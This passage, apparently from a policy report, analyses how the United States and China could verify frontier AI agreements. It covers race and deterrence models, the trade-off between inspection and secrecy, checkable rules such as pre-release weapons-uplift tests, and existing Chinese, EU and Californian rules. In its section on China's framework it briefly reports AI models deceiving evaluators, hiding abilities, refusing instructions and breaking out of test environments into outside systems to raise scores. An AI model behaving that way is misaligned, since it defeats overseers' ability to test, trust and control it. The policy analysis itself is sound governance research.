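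A less revealing check has made an agreement possible, even though the states trust each other no more than before and racing alone is just as tempting. Within the workable range, both states should prefer the lightest check that deters cheating. If the check lowers each state's payoff by 3p, each gets about 1.5 when p is just above 0.5, but only 1.2 when p is 0.6.

The cost of monitoring can rule out an agreement, just as secrecy can. In Gan's illustrative scenario of a pause in frontier development, the two countries have reason to keep their agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not any loss of secrets.

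Negotiators can also reduce what a state gains by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) assesses the stability of an agreement by how much the first state to defect improves its chance of winning the race. If racing alone were worth 4 instead of 5, a state would do better by complying once p exceeded one third. An agreement would then be possible even with a security loss of 5p.

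Checking that is enough to deter cheating could still miss much of it, however. With p just above 0.5, a state that cheated anyway would succeed almost half the time. Cheating is less tempting under Gan's own payoffs, so a 32 percent chance of discovery deters it, but a breakout would then succeed 68 percent of the time. A government that could not survive one successful breakout will want much more checking than deterrence requires, and will have to spend money and give up secrets to get it.

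The example also assumes that a government acts on the violations it discovers. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to confront violations and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If inspectors would catch a cheat with probability 0.7 but the government would act on only 60 percent of such findings, the effective p is 0.42 and a state does better by cheating than by complying. The victim in the example has a reason to act, because it gets 1 by racing and 0 by continuing to comply. Whether officials would act during a negotiation they value is a political question.

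Signing a verified agreement makes sense only if both states prefer mutual restraint to a race. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ is the strength of the rivalry. By this measure, a state that pauses alone always loses. Two equal states with capability m each score m(1 − ψ), so they gain from holding back together only if ψ is greater than 1. But the formula leaves out accidents that harm both countries, and fear of such accidents is a large part of the case for a limit.

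Two sides may fail to reach an agreement even when it would benefit both. If each expects the other to race, each still does best by racing too. They may also hold out for better terms, a tension that Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces to the economist Thomas Schelling. Governments also negotiate for reasons other than reducing danger. Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims, disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that the Nixon administration combined them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. An American government that wanted to freeze its lead in AI would propose a different limit from one that mainly feared an accident, and Beijing would try to work out which motive was behind the proposal.

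### The trade-off between transparency and security

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states spend so much on weapons when an agreement to hold back would save both sides money. They think the usual answer, fear of secret cheating, is incomplete, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access to its territory. A full answer must also explain why states refuse that access.

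In their model, one state may arm and another watches it. In each round, the watcher either offers a peaceful settlement or takes costly action, such as attacking or building up its own arms. The first state decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and then whether to invest in weapons, an effort that may fail. An agreement must meet two requirements. The transparency requirement is that monitoring makes discovery likely enough to deter secret arming. The security requirement is that monitoring doesn't reveal so much that the watcher would rather attack or build up than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if deterring secret arming takes more openness than the security requirement allows.

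This is the conflict between 0.5 and 0.4 in the example, where the inspected state simply loses something. In Coe and Vaynman's model, however, the loss matters because the inspector may use what it has learned, so each side doubts the other's promise.

They find that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Perfect monitoring would expose cheating at once, so neither state would be militarily worse off than with no agreement, and both would save the cost of arming. This result assumes that enough access can make detection certain, which is plausible for shipyards but less so for model weights, which are easily copied.

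Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors. It most heavily protected Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that both hid weapons work and guarded his life. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials took his refusals as a sign of guilt, and the inspections never reassured them before the 2003 invasion.

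Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections. The ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies could count them. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed inspectors, because civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Britain refused inspections, partly because inspectors would have seen how little war material it had, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

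The closest match to the change from 5p to 3p comes from the Cold War. In the first talks on intermediate-range missiles, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections at any time and place. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either. In the second round, Washington asked for close inspection of a single production site, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their generals were resisting inspection more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength. The two sides signed the treaty in 1987.

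That history fits the theory, but other things had changed too, above all Mikhail Gorbachev's arrival as Soviet leader in 1985. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), such leadership changes can themselves make arms control possible. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases and judged how severe each trade-off looked to officials, so the cases illustrate the theory better than they test it. They point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all global arming in two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much of the arming the trade-off caused.

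The theory's predictions for AI are mixed. Coe and Vaynman expect a mild trade-off where sites are large, few and separate from other secrets, as with plants that make nuclear material. A severe trade-off is likely where the activity is small, quick and easy to disguise, as with turning that material into a bomb. A large training run resembles the first case, while fine-tuning a finished model resembles the second. Civilian ownership of data centres should reduce the risk of exposing military secrets, unless the military uses the same chips. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that states want to limit military uses of dual-use technology without giving up valuable civilian ones. A simple ban on large data centres would be easy to check, but it would sacrifice too many of those civilian uses.

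### Race models and the effect of information

Inspections can also reveal how far a rival has progressed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines how such knowledge affects a race without an agreement. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A safe win is worth 1 to a team, a disaster 0, and a rival's safe win 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams.

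If every team can see every other team's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between teams (e), up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1) and a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With a lead of 1 or more, it chooses complete safety.

For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the paper's formulas give a zero risk of disaster if neither team knows any capability, even its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both know both capabilities. With five teams, the three figures are 60, 67 and 67 percent. A team that knows it is weak, or sees a rival close behind, reduces its safety precautions to stay competitive. But when enmity is low and capability matters little, open information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

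This matters for the design of inspections. A report that a company ran the agreed tests reveals little about how close the race is, but a report of the scores may reveal a lot. If the agreement later failed, each side would know from the scores how many precautions it could drop. Armstrong and colleagues note, however, that secrecy can prevent the trust an agreement needs, so they do not conclude that rivals should always hide their progress.

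Later models qualify the result. In Gan's model, which includes an agreement, information helps because a state that learns of a secret advance in time can respond to it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes a different assumption. In the older model, a state with full enmity considers losing the race exactly as bad as a disaster, whereas the new model allows a disaster to be much worse. C is the harm from losing control of a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds humans at almost all economically relevant work, measured in units of the value of a safe win. Each of two states either pauses, which is slower but safe, or races, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the racing state wins.

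For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with low technological uncertainty, their formulas give two thresholds for C. Below about 1.6, each state races whatever the other does. Above about 8.9, each pauses even if the other races. Between those values, each pauses if it expects the other to pause and races if it expects the other to race. Verification could help most in this middle range, by assuring each state that the other is pausing.

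An agreement is also more worth signing when winning the race brings less of an advantage over losing it. If the loser still gets 30 percent of the value of winning, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to about 0.8. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, challenges the assumption that the winner would gain a decisive advantage.

These thresholds do not show that a moratorium is in anyone's interest today. Nobody knows C, and the 15 percent is a guess based on surveys of AI researchers. The equations also assume a mild "pause" in which both states still develop superintelligence, but carefully, and one of them still wins. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a prohibition.

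### Unequal rivals and more than two parties

When one state is clearly ahead, the laggard is more likely to cheat. If the leader in the same model has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, it will pause regardless of what its rival does once C exceeds about 1.4. The laggard will keep racing until C reaches about 3.6, because cutting corners is its best hope of catching up. Between those values, an agreement would depend mostly on checking the laggard, although the leader probably has more secrets to lose from inspection. Because the leader has less to gain from cheating, it could reasonably face lighter checks, but the laggard would then have to accept terms that looked unfair.

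The size of the lead also affects how fast the checks must work. If Gan's follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up with a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. It is less clear how much such cheating matters. If Gan's original follower cheats throughout a 36-month pause while the leader does nothing, it overtakes the leader for a time, but the leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

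Disagreement about the danger is harder to deal with, because a government that worries less needs stricter checks to deter it but will accept only weaker ones. In the first example, with a security loss of 3p, suppose B thinks frontier AI is fairly safe and values a race by both at 2.5 instead of 1. B then loses little if caught, so only a p above 0.8 deters it from cheating. But B also gains little from an agreement, and would rather race than accept a p above about 0.17.

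Evidence about the risks might close a gap that wide, but better inspection equipment cannot. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm of losing control is already rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and government action since 2023. Most of this evidence is American or British, so it is weak evidence of Beijing's views. It also includes a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump revoked in January 2025.

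Each additional state is one more that could breach the agreement. If each state complies with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all comply is 0.90 for two states and 0.77 for five. In practice, compliance is unlikely to be independent, since one state's breach gives the rest a reason to stop complying. The number of inspection arrangements grows faster than the risk of a breach, from two when two states inspect each other to twenty when five do. A small agreement is easier to keep, so adding a state is worthwhile only if it has enough compute to be dangerous outside the agreement.

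### The alternatives to an agreement

The United States could instead try to stay so far ahead that it needs no agreement. Scher and Thiergart accept that strong export controls on chips and very strong security for model weights might let the United States govern frontier AI through domestic regulation, at least in the short term. In Gan's scenario, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, so better secrecy would delay the follower considerably. That share follows from assumptions about the size of the lead and the time to catch up, and nobody has measured it.

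Only the leader can choose this strategy, and it does not by itself reduce the danger from the leader's own models. It also gives the other side a reason to react. But controls can coexist with an agreement. As Scher and Thiergart point out, controls that concentrate chips in fewer countries reduce the number of governments whose help a monitoring system needs.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that a great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn its lead into lasting dominance. They want to turn such threats into a stable form of deterrence, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States would announce which projects they would disrupt, and would escalate in steps. The main trigger would be research in which AI systems design their successors with no human involvement. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best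 Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that the threat is credible because frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground and most AI companies have poor security.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone, because a state loses its project whether it gives in or carries on and is sabotaged. If either outcome is worth 0 and winning is worth 5, racing with a probability q of sabotage is worth 5(1 − q), which is more than 0 unless sabotage is certain. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project from attack is expensive, and that a state which ignores every warning reveals its intentions. Those drawbacks could make stopping the better choice in some cases, but they defend sabotage mainly as a way to slow a rival down.

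Critics also fear that poor intelligence would lead a state to attack too early, or that the decisive research would take only days or weeks and leave no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that any race for superintelligence brings the danger of mistaken attacks. The second point, if correct, is also a reason to prefer an agreement to a race.

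They hope that the threat of sabotage will push states towards inspections and enforceable limits, and do not see deterrence as a permanent substitute for agreements. But the threat also makes inspections more dangerous to accept, because an inspector who can confirm what a data centre is doing can also learn how to disable it. Coe and Vaynman explain the limits of the Iran nuclear deal similarly. The deal allowed close monitoring of civilian nuclear sites but not of military bases, where inspectors might have collected information for a later attack.

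A state can also slow down on its own, without admitting foreign inspectors. In Gan's scenario, if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the longest it can pause without being overtaken, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 80 percent to 29 percent. If both countries pause for 12 months, it falls only slightly further, to 27 percent. But a mutual pause can last longer, and after 24 months the probability falls to 7 percent. These figures apply only if the danger ends everywhere once one country reaches the final stage safely. If the follower's programme continues and remains dangerous, the probability after a mutual pause of 24 months is 79 percent.

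The leader need not stop capability research completely. At full speed it puts half its compute into this research, but in the same scenario about 0.9 percent is enough to avoid being overtaken. If it puts in only 0.5 percent and spends a quarter of its compute on safety research, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. Some domestic rules reduce the leader's own risk but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in development, when the follower can catch up with very capable systems of its own.

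Self-restraint is most attractive to a country with a comfortable lead, and only for a limited time. Rivals may not follow, because they have no reason to slow down if they cannot tell whether the leader has. To get them to respond, the leader would have to show evidence of what its companies had stopped doing.

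## Choosing rules that can be checked

To check each other, two states have to turn a broad aim, such as keeping AI under human control, into a rule that tells companies what to do, and then into claims that evidence can confirm or refute. Nobody can verify a promise to meet the aim itself, because no single piece of evidence would show that a government had broken it. For example, the aim "companies should test their models responsibly" could lead to the claim "this company ran this test on this model before releasing it", which a dated record could refute.

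In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of Chinese and Western researchers, examine how to make this change. They discuss three approaches to verifying the resulting claims, based on oversight, proof or infrastructure, and note that these vary in maturity. Narrow claims need less elaborate verification. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, an article in the newsletter amodo, suggests agreeing on a small set of them so that each side can withhold its weights and data.

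### The weapons-testing rule in full

The rule about weapons of mass destruction requires a company to test a frontier model before releasing it widely, and to deal with any unmanageable risk. Two honest governments could disagree about whether a company had complied, because the rule does not define "frontier", "test", "unmanageable" or "widely".

The parties first have to decide which models the rules cover. A company needs to know this before it starts training, so existing laws mostly use training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, while California's frontier AI law starts at 10²⁶. If a company fine-tunes a model that somebody else published, its own share of the compute may be tiny, so the rule should add the compute that went into the original. Distillation is harder to cover, because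 the older model's compute does not appear in the new developer's records. A second trigger would help by covering any model that does well enough on a short screening test, however little compute it took.

States must next choose a test. A sample safety framework by METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, follows the EU's risk categories and describes the weapons risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". This wording describes a harm but doesn't specify how to measure it. One possible test gives the same planning tasks to two groups of people without specialist training. One group may use the model and the internet, and the other only the internet. The difference between their success rates is the model's uplift.

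The rule must also specify which version of the model the testers use. Customers get a model trained to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who downloads published weights can train the refusals away. A company that plans to publish weights should therefore have to test a version with the refusals removed. This matters especially for Chinese developers, which have increasingly promoted open-weight models, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Standard.

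Companies' own documents are of little use for setting the pass mark. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded published frameworks and found that every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition. A more recent framework, which frontierrisk reviews in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, still does not define "significant" or "severe" weapons harm.

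Suppose the two states set the limit at an uplift of 10 percentage points. They would also need to set a minimum sample size, or a company could pass with a test too small to reliably detect an uplift above the limit. If a fifth of the people in each group succeed, the measured uplift is zero. But with 50 people per group, the margin of error is about 16 points, so the true uplift could still be above 10. Ruling that out would take about 125 people per group. The 10-point limit is only an illustration, and no government has said how much uplift it would accept.

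Someone must then decide whether the model has passed, and the rule has to cover what happens if nobody decides in time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed American framework on this point. CAISI, the federal centre for testing AI, would have to evaluate frontier models before release. But it could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. A government could then understaff the evaluator to weaken the rule without breaking it. If the rule instead required a verdict before any release, a slow evaluator could hold up a product for months, and neither country would give a rival that power over its companies.

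China lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Each government could name one body to judge its own companies' models, and the other government could check that body's records.

The last decision is when the test must happen. A "widely" released model might have ten million users or a thousand business customers. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, but not weights it has published. Harack and colleagues distinguish checks before, during and after training. A later check can draw on more evidence, but it finds a forbidden model only after it has been trained. Because the weapons rule restricts release, not training, a check after training is early enough if it comes before anyone outside the company gets access. That check does not address theft or the company's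 internal use of the model.

With these decisions made, the rule becomes a set of claims about a particular model, M:

- The company has declared every model it trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, including M.
- Testers ran the agreed test on M without its refusals, with at least 125 people in each group.
- The measured uplift plus the margin of error was below 10 points.
- The named body approved the result before anyone outside the company could use M.
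- The model now on sale is M.

Evidence could refute any of these claims. The claim that the company has declared every model is the hardest to confirm. Checking the last claim requires a way to compare two models without handing over either.

### Seven candidate rules

The same method works for other rules. The table compares seven that governments and researchers have discussed, ordered roughly from least to most demanding.

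| Rule | What a verifier must observe | How intrusive this is | What remains uncheckable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | Whether reports arrive on time and match outside evidence | Low, since each government chooses what to send | Incidents that no outsider noticed |
| Exchange of testing methods | Whether the methods work on models that the recipient can run | Low to moderate, because some tests contain dangerous knowledge | Whether the sender kept back its best tests |
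| Published safety frameworks | The document and every change to it | Very low | Whether staff follow it |
| Tests before release | The test record, its date, and a match between the tested and released models | Moderate to high | Dangers that the test misses, and models that nobody declared |
| Security of weights | Access controls, network connections and the results of simulated attacks | High, because inspectors learn the weak points | Copies that somebody has already taken |
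| Limits on training compute | The number of chips and what they are doing | Moderate for counting chips, higher for examining workloads | Hidden chips, and capability gained through better algorithms |
| Limits on automated AI research | Which research tasks AI systems do, and with how much compute | Very high, because it exposes the research itself | Research presented as ordinary software work |

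The rules that are easiest to check restrain companies least. Incident notification would build on the channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes specialist subgroups for it, with consultation and review after each incident. But states do not reliably report their own accidents. Harack and colleagues cite the Soviet Union's attempt to keep the Chernobyl meltdown secret.

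Exchanging test methods requires a little more openness. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the two countries could share ways of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade control. Officials would handle the more sensitive exchanges, and experts would handle the rest in unofficial meetings. Each side could get limited evidence by trying the other's methods on open-weight models to see whether they work.

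Reading a public framework takes even less effort, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have one, none of them based in mainland China. A framework can also change quickly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate update from a weaker commitment. A treaty could easily fix this by requiring such a log.

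RAND has already defined five levels of security for model weights, based on the attackers each level should withstand, and Google DeepMind's framework uses that scale. A treaty could specify a level, but confirming compliance would mean showing a rival's inspectors how the defences work. States might instead accept a verdict from a tester they both trust.

The most demanding proposals limit what companies may build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of training and dangerous AI research. The coalition would use compute thresholds and chip tracking to check the limit on scale. Dangerous research is harder to define, since the same programmer might use the same AI assistant to improve a shopping website and a training algorithm.

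Interest in a rule on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, grew in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" such research through international coordination, according to IFP, an American think tank. IFP wants the US to use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capability, and to prepare verification measures. Guidelines would be a realistic start, since they could define what counts as automated research, and compliance with a limit couldn't be measured without that definition.

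### What the Oxford study found

The Oxford-led study by Harack and colleagues, from July 2025, is the broadest assessment of which AI agreements states could verify. They deliberately make four pessimistic assumptions: developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, better algorithms quickly raise what a given amount of compute can do, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and treaties may have to cover even that work. A method that works under these assumptions should also work in easier conditions.

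The study finds that states could already verify agreements to pool resources for a common project, and agreements to share knowledge or chips if the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They could not yet verify an agreement to regulate what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. With the same effort, they might also be able to verify agreements on joint systems for detecting and answering AI emergencies, which they cannot do today. For AI-enabled weapons, the study rates verification as "very limited" now and "limited" after five years.

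States could therefore agree now to exchange test methods. Tests before release and limits on training compute fall into the same category as the regulation of data centres, although the authors think near-term methods might work for civilian AI, where less is secret. A crash programme for a few important data centres might take about a year, and broader coverage one to three years.

The study's favourable conclusion about data centres depends on equipment that does not exist at the necessary scale, including a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard. According to the study, nobody yet knows whether such a facility is possible. The five-year forecast is best read as a claim that no known obstacle rules the system out.

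Rules for weapons and other small mobile devices are much harder to check than rules for data centres. A data centre stays in one place, so inspectors can examine its equipment and then watch it, whereas a drone carries its model with it. A state could let inspectors verify a limit on a drone's autonomy by showing them that the onboard AI has no control over the trigger. But the inspection could reveal details of the weapon's design, almost any of which can help an enemy find a countermeasure, and a remote computer could still send the command to fire.

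Inspectors could instead confirm that the drone contains an approved model, but its owner could load a different one after they leave. Hardware that accepts only one model would prevent this, but it would also prevent software updates, which armed forces need often. Another proposal is to record what each device does and let a neutral party analyse the records later, perhaps years after a conflict. The devices may not have enough storage for the records, and someone would have to translate the laws of war into rules that a computer can apply.

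The November understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions falls partly into this category. States may find it easier to start with large civilian models, even if they worry more about weapons.

### What the main powers already require

A new rule will be easier to accept if it resembles one that companies already follow. The table compares the main existing arrangements by when they apply and who has inside access.

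| Arrangement | Legal force | When it applies | Who gets access, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, 2023 | Binding | When a company offers a service to the public in mainland China | Regulators, before launch for some services and by inspection afterwards |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, 2026 | Guidance | During development and use | No legal right of access for outside evaluators |
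| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Binding, with a voluntary code on how to comply | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | The European Commission, through documents and, where necessary, its own evaluation |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, 2025 | Binding | Above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for large developers | The public, through reports at release, and a state office, through incident reports |
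| US federal arrangements | Voluntary | When a company agrees | CAISI, before release if the company consents, and auditors whom the companies hire |

The Chinese measures focus on public services, but Poe Zhao, a technology analyst, told The Indian Express that regulators can also examine a model's training data and algorithms, although the duty to cooperate falls on whoever offers the service. China also uses numerical pass marks. Under technical requirements from 2024, a service needs to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample of test questions. Those questions mostly concern illegal or politically forbidden content, so the results reveal little about weapons risks, but the requirement shows that Chinese regulators are used to setting and applying pass marks.

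The newer Chinese document is closer to Western concerns about frontier AI. TC260, a national cybersecurity standards committee, issued it on 14 September under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists models deceiving evaluators, hiding their abilities or refusing instructions. It also describes reports of models that broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to improve their scores. China's foreign ministry called the framework's contents recommendations, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). Binding rules may follow, since The Standard reports that China has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents.

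The code of practice that companies can use to comply with the EU's AI Act covers similar dangers, namely cyber attacks, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code deals with risk assessment, safety frameworks, security and incident reporting. California's law also covers models that help with weapons of mass destruction or escape their developer's control. Brian Tse, who heads the research group Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts "largely agree on AI risks" but differ in how they frame and rank them.

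China's list, however, includes all the catastrophic risks in the American debate and adds threats to ideological security and cultural diversity, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고*, a Korean comparison. It also treats export controls that cut off chips and software as a safety risk. A treaty that adopted the whole list would make American chip export controls a safety violation, so negotiators would have to limit it to risks that both sides recognize.

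The larger difference is over access during development. Chinese regulators can look back at how a company trained a model, and the EU requires developers to notify it once they know a model will cross the compute threshold. Neither places an independent evaluator inside the company throughout training. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed such a role in September, but no American law requires it.

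The rules also differ on open-weight models. Zhao points out that publishing weights may not clearly count as offering a service to the public in China, in which case a company could release a dangerous model without triggering the binding rules. The EU exempts open models from some duties, but not from those for systemic risk. None of these arrangements would reliably catch a model that a state kept for its army, and all of them rely heavily on what companies report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that self-reporting does not replace outside verification.

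### Accepting each other's rules

States need not write identical rules. Under mutual recognition, each accepts that the other's rule has the same effect as its own. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), in *Pragmatic pluralism*, call this functional equivalence. They studied 327 policy documents from four international forums, including the African Union and the G20, and found that members pursued the same aims with different tools. To reduce bias in AI, for example, some used supervised trials of new systems and others required more representative data. This is evidence that governments can agree on problems, but the study compared documents rather than results, so it does not show that their tools work equally well. The forums were also not trying to police a rival.

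Company rules offer some practical support. METR (2025) drew up a version of its sample framework that combines the requirements of the EU code and California's law, so a single document may satisfy both, even though their thresholds differ by a factor of ten. California's law also allows a state office to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own if they are at least as strict.

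Rival states have recognized each other's safety approvals before. In 2017 American and Chinese aviation regulators agreed on procedures for relying on each other's approvals of aircraft and parts. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did. China could rely on American approvals in normal times because it kept the right to stop relying on them. But a crash is public, whereas a government might never learn that a foreign AI model had helped someone plan a weapon.

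For the weapons rule, the two governments could each run their own test on the same 20 open-weight models and compare the results. If the same six models fail both tests, each side has some reason to accept the other's results. If a model passes one test and fails the other, they have a specific disagreement to investigate. Neither government has to reveal a secret model, but agreement on today's open models may not carry over to stronger ones.

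Chinese experts might support this approach. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls for rigorous tests before release and for third-party assessments that others can replicate. Equivalent tests are still not enough for recognition. If only one country's rule covers models with published weights, the other country will leave those models unexamined, even though both use the same test.

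### When the rule holds and the danger grows

A company can comply fully with a rule while the danger it was meant to limit increases. Compute thresholds are the clearest example. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for capability, and the proxy gets worse as algorithms improve.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At eight months, a capability that first took 10²⁵ operations takes 1.25 × 10²⁴ two years later, well below a fixed threshold of 10²⁵. Across the plausible range, the figure after two years is between about 4 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴.

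Training runs also grow each year, so a fixed threshold covers more and more unremarkable models, and it still misses small dangerous ones. A relative threshold, such as a tenth of the largest known training run, would keep up with the frontier, but it would stop covering older models as they fell behind, including any that could still help someone make a biological weapon.

Test scores can also miss risks. If 300 attempts to get weapons advice from a model all fail, testers can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 in 100 similar attempts would succeed. Someone who makes a thousand attempts might still succeed up to ten times, and a cleverer kind of attempt might succeed more often. Testers find only the dangers they look for, and most of the frameworks graded in 2025 scored near zero on commitments to identify unknown risks. MIRI judged in 2026 that AI capabilities were still outpacing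 evaluators' ability to test them.

The usual way to keep rules current is to review them on a schedule. TC260 has published a new version of its framework every year since 2024. California's law requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, and the European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it falls to about 35 percent of its starting level in a year. Negotiators who review a threshold annually could therefore set it at about a third of the compute now needed for a capability that worries them, and the threshold would still cover that capability at the next review.

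The need to revise rules often limits how the parties can enforce them. Harack and colleagues recommend provisions for changing thresholds quickly, and note that some ways of arranging chips to prevent large training runs would be hard to change later. Rules that rely on software or records are easier to update, but each update gives the parties another chance to disagree.

Earlier triggers can also reduce the gap. Google DeepMind's framework now includes a level at which the company starts assessing and reducing a risk before the model becomes critically dangerous. A treaty could require a larger test for any model that came close to the 10-point limit, even if it passed.

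Domestic regulators can revise a rule alone, but rival states have to agree on each change, and a lower threshold may burden one of them more. The treaty must therefore say what happens if they cannot agree. If the old threshold stays in force, the state that prefers a weaker rule only has to wait. If the threshold falls automatically by a formula, a wrong estimate of h could bring thousands of harmless models under the rule. If the threshold expires unless both states renew it, either can end the limit by doing nothing.

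## Choosing who does the checking

Once two governments have a rule whose compliance can be checked, they must decide who may collect the evidence. Without a world inspectorate, they have five main options. Each side can watch the other from outside with its own satellites and spies, send inspectors into the other's territory, or let a neutral party inspect both. Each can also have its own institute test its companies' models and accept the results of the other's tests, or the two can install devices that both have examined and that report to both. States have tried some version of all five, mostly with nuclear weapons.

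### Watching from outside

The first American and Soviet agreements on nuclear missiles relied only on satellites and other national technical means, because Moscow feared that inspectors would be spies. In the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, each party promised to use its own means of observation, not to interfere with the other's, and not to deliberately hide anything from them. The SALT I Interim Agreement of the same year, which froze the number of long-range missile launchers, has the same clauses (reprinted in Aerospace Corporation, 2021). The American physicist Garwin and the Soviet physicist Sagdeev credit the ABM Treaty with establishing that such observation was acceptable.

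The negotiators wrote limits that a satellite could check. Each country could have up to 100 launchers and six radar complexes around its capital, with each complex at most three kilometres across. New early-warning radars had to stand at the edge of the country and face outward. An AI rule written this way would limit the size or power supply of data centres, but not what the chips inside are doing.

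Even so, the two sides argued about what the pictures meant. In 1973 American intelligence found new Soviet silos of an unfamiliar design, although the Interim Agreement allowed no new launchers after 1 July 1972. Moscow replied that they were launch control posts. The State Department accepted this after collecting more intelligence, but the silos still appear among the alleged breaches in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*. A worse case followed in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, far inside the country. The Soviet government denied for six years that the radar broke the ABM Treaty.

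Observation from outside requires little from the inspected state and reveals only what its rival could already find out. It can also continue if relations collapse, because inspectors don't have to enter the country. The American negotiator Rose Gottemoeller, whom Baker quotes, recalled that non-interference was one of the easiest points to settle in a later treaty. For AI, a promise not to conceal could forbid putting a training cluster underground or disguising it as a warehouse. But the 1972 clause did not require either side to change its normal construction practices, and a similar clause for AI would still allow ordinary data centre roofs, which hide the equipment inside from view.

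### Inspecting each other

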